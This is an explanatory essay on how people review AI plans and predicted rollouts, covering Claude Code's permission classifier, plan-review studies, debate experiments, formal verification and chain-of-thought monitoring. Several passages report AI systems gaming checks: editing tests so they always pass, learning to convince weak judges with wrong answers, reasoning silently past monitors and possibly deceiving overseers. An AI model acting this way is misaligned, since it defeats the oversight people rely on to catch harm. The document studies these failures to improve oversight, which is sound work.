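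Some damage also comes from combinations of actions that are harmless on their own. The robot might switch on the stove at step 20 and leave a towel beside it at step 400. A plan with eight actions has 28 pairs and one with 500 has 124,750, so nobody can check every combination.

### The futures a reviewer doesn't see

These figures cover only one plan. If the robot has ten options at each of six steps, there are a million possible futures. Watching each for ten seconds would take about 116 days without a break. With eight steps, it would take almost 32 years.

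A planner doesn't examine all of these either, because a good search skips most branches. But MuZero still simulates 800 lines of play for each move in a board game, and watching them at ten seconds each would take more than two hours. A preview therefore usually shows one rollout of the planner's highest-ranked plan.

A reviewer who sees only the route past the bookshelf can't tell that the route around the sofa scores just three points less and breaks nothing. Showing the ten best plans may not help, since all ten could pass the same shelf a centimeter apart. Grouping similar plans and showing one from each group works better, as FOREWARN did when it sorted 100 plans for a robot arm into six groups.

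A single rollout is also unlikely to show a rare disaster. If a plan has a 1 percent chance of starting a fire, a reviewer would have to watch about 300 rollouts, or 50 minutes of video, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fire.

### Everything after the horizon is one number

Planners save computation by cutting rollouts short and estimating the rest. With a horizon of H steps, the score becomes

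J = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H₋₁ + γᴴ v(ŝ_H)

where v(ŝ_H) is the value network's estimate of all the reward after the last predicted state. This number can make up most of the score. If every step earns 1 point and γ is 0.99, the total is 100 points, and the first five steps account for only 4.9 of them. Even with a 50-step rollout, about 60 points come from the estimate.

Suppose the household robot looks only two steps ahead. The bookshelf route scores −2 for those steps plus an estimated 17 for the rest. The vase falls on the third step, so the reviewer sees two uneventful steps and the estimate of 17, which would be the same if the vase didn't fall.

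Developers can extend the chosen rollout past the horizon for display by letting a policy pick the later actions, though the later frames will be less accurate. The planner never used those frames, so they may also be inconsistent with the value estimate it used to choose. Alternatively, developers could use a prediction head to estimate the chance of a breakage after the horizon and display that chance next to the value.

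### How often people stop a dangerous command

Some of the most detailed data on how people approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company replaced most permission requests with an automated classifier. The data cover proposed commands and written plans, not rollouts from a world model, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product.

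Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
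|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Adding their reviews to the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The human rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that attention declines over a session, but each tester got only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The later group may include more people who click quickly, unless Anthropic assigned the command's position at random. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than in their own code, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

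### What it means to reject a plan

In ordinary use, people rejected 3 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39 percent of its plans. They may well read a single plan more carefully than the hundredth command they are asked to approve.

The contrast can't show that reviewers catch bad plans, because nobody knows how many of the plans were bad. If 3 percent of the commands and 39 percent of the plans were faulty, perfect reviewers would produce these numbers, but so would reviewers who rejected the same shares at random.

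Rejecting a plan is also a common way to ask for changes. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) sorted 54 requests that 16 developers made while reviewing plans from Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Only 20 concerned what the software should do, how to build it or how to test it. In the other 34, developers asked for clarification, more detail or a different presentation, or told the agent how to run the session.

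### People reviewing an assistant's plans

A better test gives people some plans with known faults. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, did this with 248 people recruited online. An assistant based on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, and three of the plans were faulty. The assistant then carried out the tasks in a simulation. The researchers divided people into four groups, according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct each action during execution.

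| Task | Quality of the original plan (1–5) | People who trusted it | Success without human help | Average quality when people could edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% | 2.9 |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flight booking | 5 | 87% | 98% | 4.6–4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 4.6–4.7 |

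The trust and success columns come from the 63 people who could not change anything. On average, 86 percent of them trusted each faulty plan and 87 percent trusted each good one. Their d′, which measures how well people tell good cases from bad, was therefore close to zero.

The quality ratings apply to the text of a plan, and a plan with a low rating could still work, as the credit card plan usually did. Trust didn't correspond to success either. The currency plan never worked, because it put two transactions into one step and the assistant could carry out only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan looked fine to anyone who didn't apply the rule. The trip plan was correct, but the assistant then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error nobody could have found by reading the plan.

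Editing slightly improved the currency plan and made the good plans worse. When people could edit the alarm plan, success fell from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent. Letting people correct individual actions helped most with the trip, raising success from 6 to 23 percent among those who couldn't edit the plan. Averaged over all six tasks, neither editing plans nor correcting actions made a significant difference.

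These tasks needed only a few actions each, so length can't explain why people trusted the faulty plans; plausible text was enough. The participants weren't specialists and GPT-3.5 is an old model, but professional developers also describe shallow review. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, and six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result.

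That later check may not happen. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and concluded that they aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. According to Felder and colleagues, some of these developers assumed that the agent would follow its plan and so reviewed less code.

### Structured plans and summaries

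Felder and colleagues' own system, Waypoint, lists a plan's assumptions, highlights unusual decisions and folds away the details. The 16 developers reviewed one plan with it and another in the agent's normal plan mode. With Waypoint they made 15 requests about the software's behavior, compared with 7, and 20 about tests or evidence, compared with 6. Review, including the agent's revisions, took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 in the normal mode.

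The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan, but they did no better on a quiz about what they had reviewed. With both methods, every finished program passed the researchers' tests, so the study doesn't show whether the extra review prevented faults.

A shorter summary can save time without improving judgment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of work that a web-browsing agent had already finished. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, half the time with its ordinary record of steps and half the time with an added checklist of requirements and assumptions.

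| | Ordinary record | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers consider the difference in accuracy too small to matter. The rise in false confidence is more worrying, and the checklist's green ticks may have contributed. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met also got a green tick.

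In an earlier test, also with 12 people, a flowchart of the agent's process did worst. People recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart and 65 percent with a checklist, although the tasks differed. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A summary of a robot's plan could mislead people in the same way if it came entirely from the planner's predictions, because it would present a wrong prediction as a completed check.

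### Reviewing in stages

People can also review a long task in parts. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when an agent should pause for confirmation. They observed that users who find a bad result usually go back through the steps to the first error, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes the rest. Their algorithm estimates how long each of these activities takes and places the pauses to minimize the expected total time.

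In the shopping task, each of the eight steps had an 87.5 percent chance of being right. A user who checks only at the end has a 66 percent chance of finding something wrong and may have to search all eight steps for it. A user who checks after two steps has a 23 percent chance of finding something wrong and only two steps to search.

When 48 people tried both methods on three simulated tasks, the planned pauses reduced the average time by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of the participants preferred them. Almost all the benefit came when the error occurred early, where the pauses reduced the time by about 29 percent. They reduced it by about 2 percent when the error occurred in the middle and increased it by 4.5 percent when it occurred late.

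The agent in this experiment had already acted before each check and could redo its work. A robot can't undo breaking a vase, so it has to pause before any irreversible action. The owner could approve 20 actions, let the robot carry them out, and then look at a new preview that starts from a real observation. Later previews would then show events that were beyond the horizon of the first.

Tidying the house would then take 25 approvals instead of one, and the owner might start clicking through them as the testers did. Stages can also separate related actions. The robot would switch on the stove in the first stage and put down the towel in the twentieth, so the later preview would have to show that the stove is still on.

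### Showing the worst plausible rollout

Software could generate 300 rollouts of a plan and show the reviewer only the worst, which would take ten seconds to watch instead of 50 minutes for all of them. If the plan has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the reviewer would still have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, provided that the world model can predict such a disaster and the software ranks it as the worst.

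Ranking rollouts by reward would not work for the vase, because the vase doesn't affect the reward. The software could instead rank them with probes for named kinds of harm. It could also pick the rollouts that differ most from the rest, which might reveal a harm nobody had named.

The word "plausible" also matters, because with enough rollouts almost any plan will end in disaster in at least one of them. The software could weigh each rollout's harm against its probability, much as ReQueST balances how informative a trajectory is against how realistic it is. The reviewer also needs to know how often the bad outcome occurs and what the worst case is for other plans. Otherwise, people may reject a route because of a one-in-a-million accident and choose one whose risks they haven't seen.

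### Sending only a few cases to a person

Claude Code's auto mode goes further and keeps most decisions away from people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Harmless actions such as reading a file go ahead without a check.
2. A fast classifier that leans toward blocking looks at the rest.
3. If it objects, a slower check reasons about the action and makes the final decision.
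4. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. It hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

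In an early test, the full system missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he notes that it missed 11 percent of the planted commands and wants more independent confirmation.

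An independent test produced much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, such as deleting someone else's files. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35.

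These commands were less obviously dangerous than Anthropic's. In 132 of the 143 cases, neither the user's request nor the information the agent had gathered contained the rule that made the action wrong. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers missed 8 to 26 percent of the wrong actions and blocked only 2 to 3 percent of the permitted ones. Without those rules, a stronger checking model didn't reliably help.

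Screening may also fail because the person reviewing the flagged commands doesn't stop them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and a screen flags 9 of them along with 4 harmless ones. If the user stops flagged commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, only about one of the nine gets stopped. Automatic blocking would have stopped all nine. People may do much better when they review 13 commands, most of them dangerous, than when they review 1,000. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this, because its testers saw the dangerous command among ordinary prompts.

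Giving the rules to the agent can reduce the need for review. In 384 further runs with the rules in the request, none of the three agents proposed an action that broke them. The household robot's owner could forbid it from coming within 20 centimeters of any shelf, and the planner could discard every route that breaks this rule before anyone has to watch a preview.

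## Plans the reviewer cannot understand

A person who forbids a robot to come near shelves knows what the rule is for, but a capable planner may produce plans that nobody can understand, however much time and attention they have. Supporters of reviewing outcomes answer that the reviewer only has to judge a plan's results, just as someone who can't explain any of a chess program's moves can still recognize checkmate.

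### When the result is enough

Checkmate is easy to judge because a beginner can check the final position in a minute, and nothing afterward can change the result. A computer-checked proof has the same advantages. A small program confirms that each line follows from earlier ones, so a mathematician can accept a million-line proof without reading it. The mathematician still has to read the theorem to make sure it is the statement they wanted to prove.

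Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives more everyday examples. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. A team needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works, though not whether it stores passwords safely. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that AI systems sometimes edit a program's tests so that they always pass. Even a perfect test result is then no evidence that the program works.

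Suppose the household robot gets two jobs. The first is to fit 40 books onto a shelf that seems to hold 35, and its planner proposes 3,000 arm movements in an order no person would think of. The second is to deal with mold on the bedroom wall, and the planner designs a new coating.

| | Books | Coating |
|---|---|---|
| What the preview shows | 40 books on the shelf and an upright vase | A clean white wall |
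| When the effects end | When the arm stops | Perhaps in ten years |
| What the preview could miss | A torn page | A gas that the coating gives off |
| Whether people would agree on the result | Yes | Not on how much exposure is acceptable |
| What the owner has to know | How to count books | Chemistry that may be new even to chemists |

If 5 percent of plans of each kind would go wrong, an owner who spots nine out of ten bad results on the shelf lowers the failure rate among approved plans to about 0.5 percent. Harmful and harmless coatings look the same in the preview, so 5 percent of the approved coatings are still harmful. A test patch would help more than a second look at the preview. If half the harmful coatings can be identified within a month, about 2.6 percent of those that pass the test are harmful.

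### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

Ten years after his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky argued that people could not check the plans that would matter most. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. It includes an argument about "pivotal acts", meaning actions drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that does this. The argument has four steps:

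1. A powerful AI searches among options that people don't consider, so they can't foresee what it will propose.
2. Its outputs take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. They therefore can't tell by inspection whether the consequences will be good.
3. If people can't already carry out a pivotal act, a plan for one must use facts they don't have. They then can't work out all its results from what they know.
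4. An AI that understands its situation can choose what it shows people in order to deceive them.

Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that no AI output that people can check beforehand could save the world.

Yudkowsky compares plans that a reviewer cannot understand to the design of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could study a correct design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they didn't know. He warns that an AI could similarly influence human minds, including those of its overseers, in ways people would not understand even if they saw its strategy.

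In the same example, a trial would let a person from the thirteenth century stand in front of the machine and feel the cold air. But it would not reveal that the refrigerants in many twentieth-century machines damaged the ozone layer. Chemists recognized that danger only in the 1970s, after decades of use.

The third step applies to outcomes as well as plans, since it concerns what people can predict. But its standard is higher than a reviewer needs, because a reviewer only has to rule out unacceptable results, perhaps with help, rather than work out every result of a plan.

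### Is checking easier than devising?

The usual reply is that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. A mediocre researcher can recognize an important paper without being able to write one, and an engineer can test a computer chip without being able to design it. People could then leave the inventing to AI systems and do the checking themselves.

Skeptics object that the familiar examples come from fields where checking is easy. For example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will. Defenders answer that a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so. A reviewer could similarly reject every plan that is too hard to judge. This rule is sensible for a household robot, but it would also rule out the plans Yudkowsky considers necessary.

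Experts can miss some flaws even when they think they have understood. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four color theorem for eleven years before one of them found the mistake, and Kempe wasn't trying to fool anybody. Someone who hides a flaw on purpose only has to find one place where the reviewer will miss it, while the reviewer has to check everything. But convincing others that a flaw exists is usually much easier than finding it, which makes it attractive to have other AI systems do the searching.

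The two sides also worry about different failures. Suppose checking catches 30 percent of bad plans. A dishonest contractor who tries ten tricks has a 97 percent chance of getting caught at least once, which may be enough to deter the contractor. But a single plan that would do irreversible harm has a 70 percent chance of getting through.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that for coding agents, reliably verifying code has become harder than writing it. One reason is the Goodhart effect. Every test or rating is only a proxy for what people intend, and it can become less reliable when an agent is optimized to satisfy it.

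### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People might also learn to understand more of these plans. Game programs are useful for testing this because they play better than any person and sometimes make moves that look like mistakes to experts, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people some of AlphaZero's ideas, in work they first released as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

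Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network, looked for chess positions in which each concept mattered, and made each position and its solution into a puzzle. Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles of this kind, went through a learning phase, and then took another test. The four were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess.

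All four players improved. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Practice with similar puzzles can also raise a score. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and its result a proof of concept.

The result suggests that people can learn some of what a superhuman system has learned. But these students were among the best players in the world, and they practiced finding good moves rather than spotting bad plans. AlphaZero's training also did not reward it for misleading them.

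### Splitting a plan into parts

A reviewer who can't understand a whole plan may still be able to judge its parts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this approach on court rulings against defendants who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. Participants checked 204 cases against a list of seven legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant maintained or improved precision (the share of reported defects that were real) for all seven requirements and recall (the share of real defects that participants reported) for six. Participants sometimes relied on the assistant too much but caught most of its mistakes.

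Splitting works well here because the law already lists the requirements. For most plans, somebody has to write the list, and small errors in judging each part add up. Suppose a plan has 20 parts, and a person judges each part correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The person would approve every part of a plan with one bad part only about 2 percent of the time, but would also reject at least one part in about 64 percent of plans with no bad parts, so the reviewer would have to look again at many harmless parts.

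The approach also assumes that a harmful plan has at least one part that looks harmful, but neither the lit stove nor the towel looks harmful on its own. Splitting up the coating plan wouldn't help the owner either, because mixing, heating and spreading are all ordinary steps, and the danger is in what they produce.

### Setting AI systems against each other

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems debate an answer in front of a human judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent looking for weak points.

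*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains the theory in terms of what a limited judge can check. For some hard problems an AI can supply a short certificate, such as a filled-in Sudoku. But there may be no such certificate for a claim like "this plan works whatever the cat does". In a debate, a proposer and a critic take turns making arguments c₁, c₂, …, c₂ₙ, and the judge v rules on the transcript. In the simplest version, the proposer can always win if

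there is a c₁ such that for every c₂ there is a c₃ such that … v accepts.

For the household robot, the critic could choose what the cat does and the proposer how the robot responds. The judge could not read all the possible exchanges but only has to examine the one that takes place. In the theory, the proposer has a winning strategy exactly when its answer is correct.

This result assumes that both sides find their best arguments and that the judge can correctly decide the last, simplest question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a later method that handles a wider class of problems, but its guarantees hold only on average and under a weaker assumption about how the debaters behave.

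Debating a predicted outcome also assumes that at least one debater knows what would really happen. If both rely on a world model that wrongly predicts a successful grasp, neither will mention the failure. If the critic knows that someone will put a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera, it can say so, but the judge needs evidence other than the video to check this, which is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

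### Do assisted judges do better?

The largest recent experiment with people gives debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), 507 people judged which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development was true. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be true or false.

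| Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is probably smaller than it looks. The debate group started below 50 percent, so guessing after reading would have raised its score by about nine points. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size a result of 57.6 percent is within the normal range for guessing. The votes are better evidence, and they took little extra work, since the researchers only had to combine separate judgments. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

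Rhetoric can also keep people from benefiting from a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used longer arguments, professional jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not it was right, so switching a trick from one side to the other changed the verdicts by about 17 points.

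Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average trick may be weaker than the ones they tested. But this selection makes the experiment more relevant to training, which would also favor arguments that win.

Results with AI judges depend on which models take part. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, using the weaker model in each pair as the judge. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, lowering the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs,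 the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to trust its claims without checking them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

Critics can also help keep a judge reliable while a model trains on the judge's rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge to assign rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge with wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticized each solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without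 it, compared with 77.3 percent for training on the correct answers.

However, the critic needed a word limit, because in early runs without one it learned to write at great length and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that, by default, training with debate probably produces critics that fool the judge.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, not predicted futures. Elasky and colleagues' finding suggests that a critic could help with previews when the reviewer can check its claims. If a critic says that the vase falls in the third frame, the robot's owner can check this in seconds. If it says that the coating will release a harmful gas, the owner has a reason to order a laboratory test but can't settle the question by looking at the wall again.

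### Proof inside a world model

A proof can cover predicted futures that no person has inspected. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee requires three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines what is acceptable, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification according to the model. The world model can be incomplete, but it must cover every effect that matters to the specification, if possible by overestimating the range of what could happen.

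Suppose the specification requires the household robot's elbow to stay at least 5 centimeters from the vase. The world model allows for a positioning error of up to 1 centimeter per step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ + wₜ, with |wₜ| ≤ 1 cm

Here x is the elbow's position along a line toward the vase, a is the commanded movement and w is the error. After n steps the elbow can be at most n centimeters from its planned position. If a five-step plan keeps the elbow at least 12 centimeters from the vase, the actual distance is always at least 7 centimeters. The proof covers every combination of errors, including ones that would almost never appear in a sample of rollouts. Over 500 steps the possible error would grow to five meters, so the robot would have to measure its position along the way to keep the guarantee useful.

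The owner can now accept the plan without understanding it, but has to trust the model and the specification. If a wheel slips 8 centimeters and the model doesn't account for it, the elbow hits the vase even though the proof is valid within the model. If the robot shakes the shelf and the vase falls without the robot touching it, the robot has still met the specification. Instead of checking the plan, the owner has to check whether the model covers what can happen in the house and whether the specification covers what they want to prevent. This is worth doing carefully because people can reuse the answers for many plans.

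For learned world models, it is hard to show that reality stays within the model's limits. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model and build a simpler symbolic version that software can verify. It cites earlier results where researchers could measure the error of such simplifications or guarantee safe improvements to a policy. This is still a research program, and a reviewer could not yet use it on a robot in a cluttered house.

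The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* accepts verification as an important part of AI safety but warns against overstating what it can do. The speaker doubts that explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some risks would remain in systems that nobody can verify this way.

Proof answers part of Yudkowsky's argument, because people don't need to understand the steps of a plan if they understand the model and the specification. The third step of his argument still applies to the model. If a plan depends on physics that people don't know, a model of its effects has to include that physics, and people would have to decide whether to believe it. A proof that the coating is safe would need a model of how its molecules behave over ten years.

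### Plans without written reasoning

When people can't judge a plan by its result, they may look at the reasons for it. Language models often write out their reasoning as they work, and a reviewer or another AI system can check that text for signs of a mistake or a trick. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in December 2026 that this check is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

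The news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. It expresses difficulty as the time a strong student would need. Earlier models could solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. The trend will probably continue, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better initial training can do more reasoning without writing it out.

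A model that has to write out its steps to solve difficult problems leaves a record of how it worked out a complicated plan. If it can do this without writing the steps out, it can present a ten-step plan and a short justification but omit the comparison that led to the plan. The mathematics test doesn't show how often this happens in planning, but it does mean that when the written reasoning contains no warning, that is weaker evidence that the model found no problems.

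A separate simulator can still run the plan's commands, regardless of what the model wrote about them. That is enough for the 40 books but much less useful for the coating, where a chemist would most want to read how the planner ruled out a harmful gas.
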